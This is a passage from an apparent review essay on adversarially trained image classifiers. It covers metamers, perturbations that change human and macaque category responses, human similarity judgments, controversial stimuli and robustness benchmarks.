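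Whether metamers transfer between networks matters for the claim that networks have their own natural properties. Adversarial perturbations often transfer, which suggests that networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns. Metamers mostly don't, so networks have no common standard by which a patch of noise resembles a chair. Many networks can fit the same photographs and disagree about other images, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same observed emeralds and disagree about others. If a network's natural properties were those shared by the inputs it treats as alike in its last stages, each ordinary network would have a set that was partly its own.

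People might have private oddities of this kind too. Nobody can make metamers for an individual brain, because that requires access to its internal responses. Feather and colleagues think human oddities are unlikely to explain the gap. Changes in training and design substantially reduced the networks' oddities, so a recognition system can do without many of them. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have none.

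### Does the recipe decide the result?

For any photograph, a network has a huge number of metamers, and step 3 finds only one of them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argued that the way researchers search for these images largely determines what they conclude. They wrote the search as minimizing

$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2}+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x),$$

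where $x_t$ is the target photograph, $x$ is the image under construction and $g$ gives the internal vector. The first part is the same kind of mismatch as before. The second part, with weight $\lambda$, is an optional preference for some images over others. Feather and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues mostly left it out. Other researchers had used it to favour smooth, natural-looking images, and some of them concluded that even the late layers of ordinary networks agree with human perception. Nanda and colleagues added a third version, which favours images that look as different as possible from the target.

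They scored each network by the share of finished images that LPIPS rates as closer to the target photograph than to the random noise they started from:

| Network | No preference | Preference for natural-looking images | Preference for images unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, adversarially trained | 0% | 41% | 1% |
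| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51% | 46% | 14% |

The robust ResNet-18's similarity judgments look fairly close to people's in the first two columns and completely different in the third. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks with the version that has no preference, because it doesn't favor a result in advance.

The third column may overstate how different some of the images look to people. The search used LPIPS, which is itself computed from a neural network, to push images away from the target, and LPIPS was also the measure of how far away they ended up. The examples in the paper look nothing like their targets, but the surveys of people covered only images made with no preference.

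In those surveys, workers chose which of two pictures, the target or the starting noise, looked more like the finished image. They chose the target 99.5% of the time for the robust ResNet-50 and 5% of the time for the ordinary one. This test is much easier than naming the object, which is probably why the robust network did so much better here than in Feather and colleagues' experiment. On CIFAR-10, workers chose the target 96% of the time for the robust ResNet-18 but only 39% of the time for the robust VGG-16, although the two networks had similar robust accuracy (51% and 48%). Nanda and colleagues also found that robustness alone doesn't make a network ignore the same differences that people ignore.

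The objection weakens evidence that a network matches people more than evidence that it doesn't. If people can't recognize some of a network's metamers, the network doesn't use something that people need, however the researchers found those images. But if people recognize all the metamers in an experiment, a different search might still find some that they can't. The evidence that ordinary networks fail is therefore secure, but the evidence that robust networks do better depends on which images the search happens to find.

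### Changing what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to compute image perturbations intended to change how people categorize the images. In earlier studies, perturbations computed from ordinary networks had shifted people's forced choices by a few percentage points.

Their images had 224 by 224 pixels, and they measured a perturbation by its length, $\|\delta\|_2$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On this scale, the greatest possible distance between two images is 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They estimated that random changes up to a length of 30 don't disturb people's recognition of objects, so they concentrated on perturbations within that limit. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.077, or 20 steps on the 256-level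 scale. That length is ten times the limit of 3 that they used to train their main robust network. People can see such a change, but it isn't much larger than the largest that Veerabadran and colleagues used, 16/255 per value, which gives a length of 24 in an image of this size.

The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories, with no time limit. There were two kinds of attack. One only pushed the image away from its original category, and the other pushed it toward a chosen one:

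- Perturbations that pushed an image away from its category, computed from the robust network at a length of 30, led people to name a different category about 90% of the time. Those from an ordinary network had very little effect.
- Perturbations toward a chosen category led people to name that category 60% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. Those from an ordinary network didn't move people toward the chosen category, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph from it.

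The effect didn't depend much on the starting picture. The success rate was 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and 70% for random noise, perhaps because noise contains no other animal to compete with the target. For some categories, though, the images made from noise were often unconvincing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect isn't just a result of seeing the images briefly.

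This result is far stronger than the 52% to 57% in the earlier comparisons of paired images. People mostly rejected the original category, even though it was among the nine options. They could not answer "none of these", so some may have picked the nearest option for a strange-looking picture, but an accidental resemblance would hardly produce the intended animal 60% of the time. These images are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people see a relevant change. If the network's label for a dog changes to "bird" and most people also say "bird", the network and the people are classifying the picture the same way.

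The agreement isn't complete. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did to make errors at the same rate. The second network had the same design and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights. The comparison is fair in that the attackers had direct access to neither this network nor the people. A training budget of 1 produced perturbations that affected people less than those from a budget of 3, and a budget of 10 also made the attacks somewhat less efficient. Gaziv and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 networks, and they don't claim that people acquire their robustness through anything like adversarial training.

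### Neurons in monkeys and people

Behaviour is only the end result of a long process, so other experiments looked at neurons. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last main stage of the pathway monkeys use to recognize objects, and it corresponds loosely to a network's internal vector. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked individual recording sites in a monkey's IT.

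They couldn't compute gradients through the monkey's brain, so they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses of 21 sites and used it to compute the perturbations that should change each site's response the most. They showed the perturbed images to the monkey, adjusted the network to the new responses, and repeated the process, for six days in all. To compare sites with network units, they divided each change in response by how much that site's or unit's response normally varies across natural images.

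Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, and units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The measured sensitivity of the monkey's sites is a minimum, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model of its neurons, while the attack on the networks had full access.

The monkey's neurons were surprisingly easy to influence. Each site had a preferred kind of image, such as a category of object. A perturbation with an average length of 4 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to its favourites. At a length of 10, the sites fired 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. But the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category. A strong response at one site therefore doesn't mean that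 the animal sees the corresponding object, and equal sensitivity doesn't show that networks and neurons respond to the same things. Better evidence that they do is that the attacks affected the neurons much more than random noise or blending with another photograph did. Fitting the network to the monkey still mattered, since the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

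Later work has aimed at finer control. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that subtle perturbations added to ordinary scenes can accurately produce patterns of activity, chosen in advance by the experimenters, across a whole population of IT neurons.

Networks that predict neurons' responses equally well can differ in how well they control those neurons. Researchers usually compare a network with a brain by how well the network's activations predict neurons' responses to natural images. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, notes that a network could do well on this test by exploiting spurious correlations. Suppose a neuron fires $10x_1$ times per second, and a second quantity $x_2$ happens to equal $x_1$ in every natural image. A model that predicts $10x_2$ makes no mistakes on natural images. But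 if we used it to raise the firing rate from 10 to 20, we would double $x_2$, and the neuron would still fire at 10 because $x_1$ hadn't changed.

Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) therefore compared networks by how well they could control neurons in macaque IT. An abstract on this work, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment*, describes an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust version that predicted responses to natural images almost equally well. The experimenters used each network to make images meant to drive a neuron to a series of specified levels, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's images moved the firing rate precisely, while the ordinary network's did so far less precisely. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*,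 report from the wider evaluation that a network that predicts responses well can't necessarily control them.

Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) report a similar result for human hearing in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*. They synthesized sounds for which an ordinary network and a robust one make unrelated predictions of responses in the auditory cortex. When people heard these sounds in a brain scanner, the robust network predicted their responses substantially better in every region tested. It had no advantage with natural sounds. This may explain why Feather and colleagues, who used natural sounds and images for their brain comparisons, found no reliable link between how well a network predicts brain responses and how recognizable its metamers are.

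### How much agreement does transfer need?

A perturbation made from a robust network can change what people see even if the network and people agree only in part, so these results don't show that the network processes images much as we do.

Suppose a person has something like a score for "cat", and near a given image this score rises fastest in one direction. A network's score rises fastest in another direction, and the cosine of the angle between the two is $c$. If we move the image a distance $\varepsilon$ in the network's direction, the person's score rises as much as it would if we had moved $c\varepsilon$ in the person's own best direction. An image with 150,528 pixel values has so many possible directions that a random one typically has a $c$ of only about $1/388$, ignoring its sign. For a perturbation of length 30, we get:

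| Direction of the perturbation | Angle to the person's best direction | Equivalent length in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.9° | 0.08 |
| $c=0.1$ | 84° | 3 |
| $c=0.5$ | 60° | 15 |

A network whose direction is 84 degrees away from the person's is nearly as far off as it could be, yet its perturbation affects the person about 39 times as much as random noise of the same length. The calculation is only a sketch, because real attacks take hundreds of steps and recompute the direction each time. But it shows why people can be indifferent to random changes and still be vulnerable to a network that resembles them only slightly. It may also explain why perturbations from ordinary networks had such small effects, if those networks' directions are nearly at right angles to ours.

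So transfer shows that people use some of the same patterns as a robust network. It doesn't show what share of the network's patterns people use, or whether the network uses everything that people do. For example, a network might register which parts of an animal are in a picture but not where they are. An attack that starts from a photograph of a dog would strengthen cat-like ears and eyes where the dog already has ears and eyes, and people would report a cat. A metamer that starts from noise could scatter the same parts anywhere, and people would see a jumble. This network would do well in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment and badly in Feather and colleagues'.

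## Similarity judgments of people and networks compared

The experiments with metamers and perturbations compare people and networks mainly by how they label images. Two classifiers can give every image the same label and still differ on whether a lizard is more like a dog or a leaf. Psychologists have long asked people to make such similarity judgments, and researchers can measure similarity in a network by comparing its internal vectors.

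### Two ways of asking

In the *odd-one-out* task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared dozens of networks with 1.46 million answers that an earlier team had gathered from about 5,300 online workers. The pictures came from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. Some triplets are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and others are harder, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. To find out how often people agree, the earlier team gathered 25 answers for each of 1,000 sampled triplets. They calculated that no model could match people's answers more than about 67% of the time, a limit called the noise ceiling. Guessing would match them 33% of the time.

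In the *two-choice* task, people see a reference image and say which of two other images is more similar to it. One dataset of these judgments, BAPPS, uses small patches of photographs that researchers distorted in various ways. Another, NIGHTS, uses computer-generated pictures that differ in things like pose, colour and the number of objects.

For both tasks, researchers usually measure how alike two images are for a network by the cosine of the angle between their internal vectors:

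$$\text{sim}(x_1,x_2)=\frac{z_1\cdot z_2}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|}.$$

The odd one out in a triplet is the image outside the most similar pair. In the two-choice task, the network's answer is the image with the higher cosine similarity to the reference.

Suppose a toy network has internal vectors with two entries, one for green, leafy texture and one for animal parts. A lizard has the vector $(3,2)$, a leaf $(4,0)$ and a dog $(0,3)$. The cosine for the lizard and the leaf is $12/(3.61\times 4)\approx 0.83$, and for the lizard and the dog it is $6/(3.61\times 3)\approx 0.55$. Now double the second entry of every vector:

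| Vectors | Lizard and leaf | Lizard and dog | Leaf and dog | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0 | Dog |
| Second entry doubled | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | Leaf |

If the lizard is the reference in a two-choice task, the network's answer also changes from the leaf to the dog. Both versions contain the same information about the three pictures and differ only in how much weight each property gets.

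AlexNet agreed with people on 50% of the THINGS triplets, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet agreed on only 37%. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used some of the human answers to learn a linear transformation of each network's vectors, and tested it on objects they had left out. After this transformation, the best networks, which had learned from captions or from billions of photographs, reached 60–61.5%. Much of the information people use to compare objects was therefore already in the vectors, but weighted differently from how people weight it.

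Networks' accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how closely they agreed with people's similarity judgments. Network size and architecture also made little difference, but the training objective and training data did matter.

Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't include any adversarially trained networks, and nobody seems to have compared ordinary and robust versions of the same network on odd-one-out answers. Whether adversarial training makes those answers more like people's is therefore an open question. The nearest evidence is from monkeys. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures how well two systems agree, image by image, in the evidence they provide for a classification. Nine adversarially trained networks agreed with recordings from monkey visual cortex no better than ordinary networks did. They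 agreed closely with one another, despite having different architectures, and much less with ordinary networks. Adversarial training therefore seems to give networks a shared similarity structure, but by this measure it is no closer to the monkey's than that of ordinary networks.

### Robust networks as judges of likeness

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison on the two-choice task in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They started from CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They made each network robust to changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value by training it further on ImageNet, either with its labels or without them. The method without labels trained the network to give a perturbed image the same internal vector that the original network gave the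 unaltered image.

They then measured how often each network's choice matched the human one. For the attacked scores, they perturbed the reference image by up to 4/255 to make the network choose wrongly:

| Network | Training | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | Adversarial, no labels | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
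| CLIP | Adversarial, with labels | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO | Ordinary | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO | Adversarial, no labels | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

The CLIP rows are for a convolutional version, and three transformer versions also improved. The improvement on unaltered images matters most because the pictures in NIGHTS differ by far more than the perturbations used in training, so the training affected comparisons it did not directly target. The gain also can't come only from the labels, since it appeared without them. For DINO on NIGHTS, however, it was less than one percentage point.

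The robust CLIP networks' judgments of image similarity moved closer to people's, but their accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other classification datasets fell. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses meaningless features, leaving the network to rely on features that correlate with what people recognize. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

### Texture and shape

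Some differences between people and networks involve visible properties, such as shape and texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which these two cues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly went by the shape and called it a cat, while ordinary ImageNet networks mostly went by the texture and classified it as an elephant.

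The person and the network both respond to elephant skin, but the network gives it more weight. In Quine's terms, they space the same qualities differently, which is a much milder disagreement than one about properties that only the network can detect.

Later work reduced networks' bias toward texture with altered training images, larger datasets or adversarial training, and Croce and colleagues cite evidence that robust networks rely more on shape than on texture. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023), an adversarially trained transformer did best on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and on sketches and silhouettes. It also had 50% more weights than the largest convolutional network in the comparison, so its size may have helped. Reducing the bias doesn't remove every difference from people, since Feather and colleagues found that metamers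 from a network's late layers were still unrecognizable to people after training on altered textures.

### Do networks that resemble people resist attacks?

If adversarial training makes networks more like us in some ways, we might expect human-like networks to be more robust in general. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 networks. They used each network's scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare networks with brains and behaviour. The benchmarks measure how well a network predicts recordings from monkey visual cortex, matches human behaviour, or performs tasks such as recognizing distorted pictures. The researchers then attacked each network with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose budgets far below 4/255, the standard for ImageNet networks, so that the networks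 would differ and not all fail.

The average scores predicted robust accuracy poorly. The neural average explained at most 13% of the variance between networks. The behavioural average explained 7% at the smallest perturbation budget and nothing statistically significant at the other two. The task average explained the most, up to 27%. Many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at the two larger budgets.

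A few benchmarks were much better indicators of robustness. Two of them measure how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in early visual cortex to images of natural textures. The others use pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues conclude that the best indicators of robustness assess a "preference for texture information over shape". But by their own description, a network scores higher on the conflicting pictures when it follows the shape. The more sensible reading is that robust networks tend to go by shape and also tend to resemble early visual cortex in how they process texture, which isn't the same as preferring texture.

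These are correlations across networks that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show whether making a particular network more human-like would make it more robust.

### Training networks on human similarity

The direct test is to train a network on human judgments and then attack it. DreamSim, a perceptual metric, combines three networks and is tuned on the human judgments in NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues found that it matched people on 96.2% of unaltered NIGHTS triplets, but on 0.5% when they attacked the reference image. Tuning the ordinary CLIP network from the table on the same judgments raised its agreement with people on unaltered triplets from 87.2% to 95.4%, but its agreement under attack stayed at 0.0%.

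After tuning on the human answers, the robust CLIP network, which had undergone label-free adversarial training, improved from 90.6% to 95.3% on unaltered images and from 74.3% to 85.6% under attack, although the tuning used no perturbed images. Croce and colleagues speculate that tuning narrows a network to the few features the task requires, which in a robust network are mostly robust. In an ordinary network, the human answers don't show which of the features that produce those answers are fragile, because a feature can match people's judgments on every picture in the set and still differ from them on a perturbed one.

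Training networks to match brain activity has had more success. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) tuned a network so that one of its late layers matched recordings from that part of the brain in macaques. The closer the match, the more the network's behaviour resembled people's and the better it resisted adversarial attacks. But the gains didn't extend to kinds of objects missing from the recordings.

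Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of seven networks whose first stage imitates early visual cortex. They had to leave these networks out of their analysis because AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly. An attack that follows gradients can fail because a network's gradients are uninformative, even though perturbations that would fool the network exist.

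Other work links human similarity judgments with "robustness" to unusual images rather than to adversarial attacks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The more human-like networks did better on three sets of images, even after a correction for their ordinary accuracy. One set contains sketches, and another contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the usual objects. The third, ImageNet-A, contains "natural adversarial examples", which are photographs that most ImageNet networks get wrong. Nobody has perturbed these photographs, so doing well on them is not evidence that a network would resist an attacker.

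Sucholutsky and Griffiths also predicted something less expected, which concerns learning from very few examples. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?", and a student who would answer a fraction $\epsilon$ of them differently. Each answer then gives the student

$$1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

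bits of information. This is 1 if they always agree, about 0.53 if they disagree on 10% of questions, and 0 if they disagree on half. But at 90% it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that the answers are nearly always reversed can reverse them back. The 491 networks fitted the prediction, in that those with high or low agreement with people learned new classes from a few examples better than those in the middle. So a similarity structure unlike ours isn't necessarily a handicap in learning our categories, provided it differs from ours systematically.

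### Fine likeness and likeness of meaning

The two-choice collections mostly test how alike pictures look. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that people mostly sort the THINGS triplets by broad categories such as animals, food or vehicles, because the triplets are random. A network could get better at matching one kind of judgment without getting better at matching the other.

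Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to improve the broad kind. Their method, AligNet, works as follows:

1. Take a large network and learn a linear transformation of its vectors that best reproduces the human answers on THINGS, including how uncertain people were.
2. Run the ImageNet photographs through this transformed network, the teacher, and sort them into clusters.
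3. Form new triplets, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record how alike the teacher makes each pair.
4. Train other networks to reproduce these similarities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher matched 61.7% of the human answers it was tested on. To see what the other networks had gained, the team collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people at three levels. The coarse triplets mix very different categories, the fine ones ask for distinctions within a category, and the class-boundary ones test whether people and networks divide categories in the same place:

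| Level | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks can score higher than people's agreement with one another because the team compared them with the majority answer, which is less erratic than any one person's. Before the training, some networks did barely better than guessing on coarse triplets, while the best divided categories almost exactly as people did. Like the toy network above, one transformer placed lizards near plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. After the training, it placed them near other animals. The gains were largest at the coarse level and smaller at the fine one.

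AligNet also made the networks more accurate on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points, and on test photographs from different subgroups than the training photographs, such as other dog breeds. Both tests measure accuracy under natural shift, without an attacker. Given what happened to DreamSim under attack, I wouldn't expect the AligNet networks to withstand optimized perturbations unless they were also adversarially trained.

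So far, adversarial training has shown its benefit on judgments of how alike pictures look, which may be easier to match than judgments of semantic similarity. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that all the vision transformers they tested agreed closely with people on fine-grained similarity. Agreement on coarse, semantic similarity better indicated whether people could predict what a network's features respond to. Better agreement on looks also does not always carry over to categories. When Croce and colleagues tuned the label-free robust CLIP network on NIGHTS, it became worse at separating neutral from explicit photographs by finding the nearest labelled example, and its accuracy on the neutral ones fell from 88.6% to 78.4%.

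People's similarity judgments also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977 for this reason, and because the judgments aren't symmetric. A person may find $A$ more like $B$ than $B$ is like $A$, but the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions. The paper also cites Goodman, the author of the grue puzzle, among others, for the view that no single definition covers what makes things alike. In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment* (2026), Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues collected people's similarity ratings of medical images and household objects while varying the context of the task. Networks trained on the ratings performed very differently depending on which context the ratings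 came from.

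## Where robust networks still disagree with people

Most of the evidence that adversarial training makes networks more like people comes from images that researchers made with one robust network. A stricter test would search for images on which the network and people disagree. Researchers can't run that search directly on a person, so they make images on which two networks disagree and ask people what they see.

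### Setting two networks against each other

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced the controversial stimulus, an image optimized so that two classifiers confidently disagree about it. Suppose network A classifies an image as a 7 and network B classifies it as a 3. A person who sees a 7 disagrees with B, a person who sees a 3 disagrees with A, and a person who sees no digit disagrees with both. Every possible answer counts against at least one network, so the experimenters don't have to assume in advance what the image shows. An ordinary adversarial attack, by contrast, assumes that small changes leave the correct label unchanged.

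Ordinary photographs are much less useful for comparing networks. Golan and colleagues point out that a network could match people's answers on nearly all of them by relying on an artifact, such as traces left in the images by the phones pet owners use.

To make an image controversial between 7 and 3, they maximized the score

$$c=\min\{p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. They treated each digit as a separate yes-or-no question, so a network could detect several digits or none. If the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the score is 0.80. If B also detects a 7 with probability 0.9, the last term falls to 0.1, and so does the score. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixel values in whichever direction raises the score.

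In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely it was that each digit was present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. Their ratings correlated best with a *generative* classifier, which has a separate network for each digit, trained to produce images of that digit, and picks the digit whose network best accounts for the image. There were two adversarially trained networks. The one trained against changes of limited length came fourth out of nine, and the one trained against changes limited at each pixel was in the group that did significantly worse.

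The second experiment used CIFAR-10, seven classifiers and 60 people. A hybrid network, trained both to classify photographs and to estimate how likely an image is to be a natural one, predicted people's ratings best. The two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of all the ordinary ones, and did about as well as the hybrid on the controversial images alone. Adversarial training therefore seems to have helped on CIFAR-10, but none of the classifiers in either experiment reached the noise ceiling. In some images that set the hybrid against a robust network, people saw the robust network's class, while in others they saw both classes or neither.

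### Ignoring changes that people see

An adversarial example in the usual sense shows that a network is too sensitive. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite failure, in which a network is too insensitive and keeps its answer when a change alters what people see. In one of their examples, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 makes people see a 5, but networks that are too insensitive still classify it as a 3. Metamers reveal a similar insensitivity, but a metamer can differ from the original image by any amount.

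Robust networks can still disagree with people because distance in pixel values doesn't match human judgment. Suppose the smallest change that makes people see a picture of a 3 as a 5 has size 0.3, while a change of size 0.5, perhaps one that only lightens the background, leaves a picture that everyone still sees as a 3. A network that resists changes up to 0.2 may misclassify the lighter 3, but one that resists changes up to 0.5 must classify the 5 as a 3, so no limit on the size of changes rules out both mistakes.

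A better measure of distance would avoid these disagreements, but for any image of a 3, it would have to place every other image that people call a 3 closer than any image they call something else. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the images correctly, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest known example.

They tested this on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks resisted large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit toward it within a limit. A team member also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified the altered images, and an image counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to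 1, the program changed the digit in 37% of cases and the hand edits changed it in 88%.

The following table shows how often three networks agreed with people's new label on images that people had relabelled:

| Change allowed | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained, budget 0.3 | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% | 58% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% |
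| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% |

Only the middle row tests the adversarially trained network on perturbations within the size it was trained to resist. The generative classifier has the same design as the model that best predicted people's ratings in the MNIST experiment by Golan and colleagues, yet here it did worse than an ordinary network. A classifier can therefore look the most human-like in one test but not in another.

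Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them. Its labels matched people's on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images in which people no longer see the original digit.

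Such a network can still score well on ordinary MNIST because the digits are centred, straightened and clean. The number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well there, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although it isn't what makes a figure an 8. Tramèr and colleagues call features like this *overly robust*. Like non-robust features, they predict the label in the collection, but people don't rely on them. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training made networks more sensitive, but those trained with large budgets still agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

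A change of 0.3 per pixel is about 77 steps on the 256-level scale, nearly ten times the usual limit for colour photographs. The same failure could still occur at the usual limit if the pictures are small enough or the attack strong enough.

### Robust accuracy and the images behind it

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks mainly with AutoAttack. In April 2026 its highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, was 73.71%, for a network that classified 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly. An ordinary network on the same list has a robust accuracy of 0%, and an early adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. The best entry from 2020 already had 65.87%, and the record dates from 2024, so progress has slowed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the highest robust accuracy was 42.66%. Some scores also fell after publication, including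 one that dropped from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a more suitable attack.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the record and asked how much further the same method could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different numbers of computer-generated images and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked photographs:

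$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. As the network and the training set grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only $E$. Even with perfectly realistic images, this remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

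Coming close to that limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record network needed somewhat more than $10^{21}$. The exact limit could easily be wrong, because the formula is extended so far beyond the data, but it suggests that more computing power alone won't be enough to reach it.

To find out why a limit might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which the attack had fooled their network. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. Average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images. The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which would give them an overall accuracy of 90.46% if they were right about all the other 7,371 images.

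An attacked image was classed as invalid if fewer than two of its four raters gave the original label and no rater gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. The benchmark counts these cases as failures, although the network and the raters agree. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

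That leaves 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, in which people could generally still identify the object but the network couldn't. This is a large disagreement for one of the easiest collections of photographs, and the changes to the images stayed within the limit used in training. The figures are rough, since three raters from the research team are a small and not very independent sample. The attack was also fitted to the network, not the raters, so 96.46% doesn't estimate how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them.

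### The set of images a network accepts

The tests so far start from photographs or compare a few classifiers. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the set of all images that a network accepts as members of a class. For the class "cat", this set contains every possible image that the network labels "cat" with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixel values to raise the probability of "cat" until it passed 0.9.

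They then estimated in how many independent directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the *participation ratio* is

$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\cdots}.$$

Three directions with a variance of 1 each give $9/3=3$. Variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. A second estimate, based on the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, gives only a lower bound for the large sets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so no set can have more than 3,072 dimensions:

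| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

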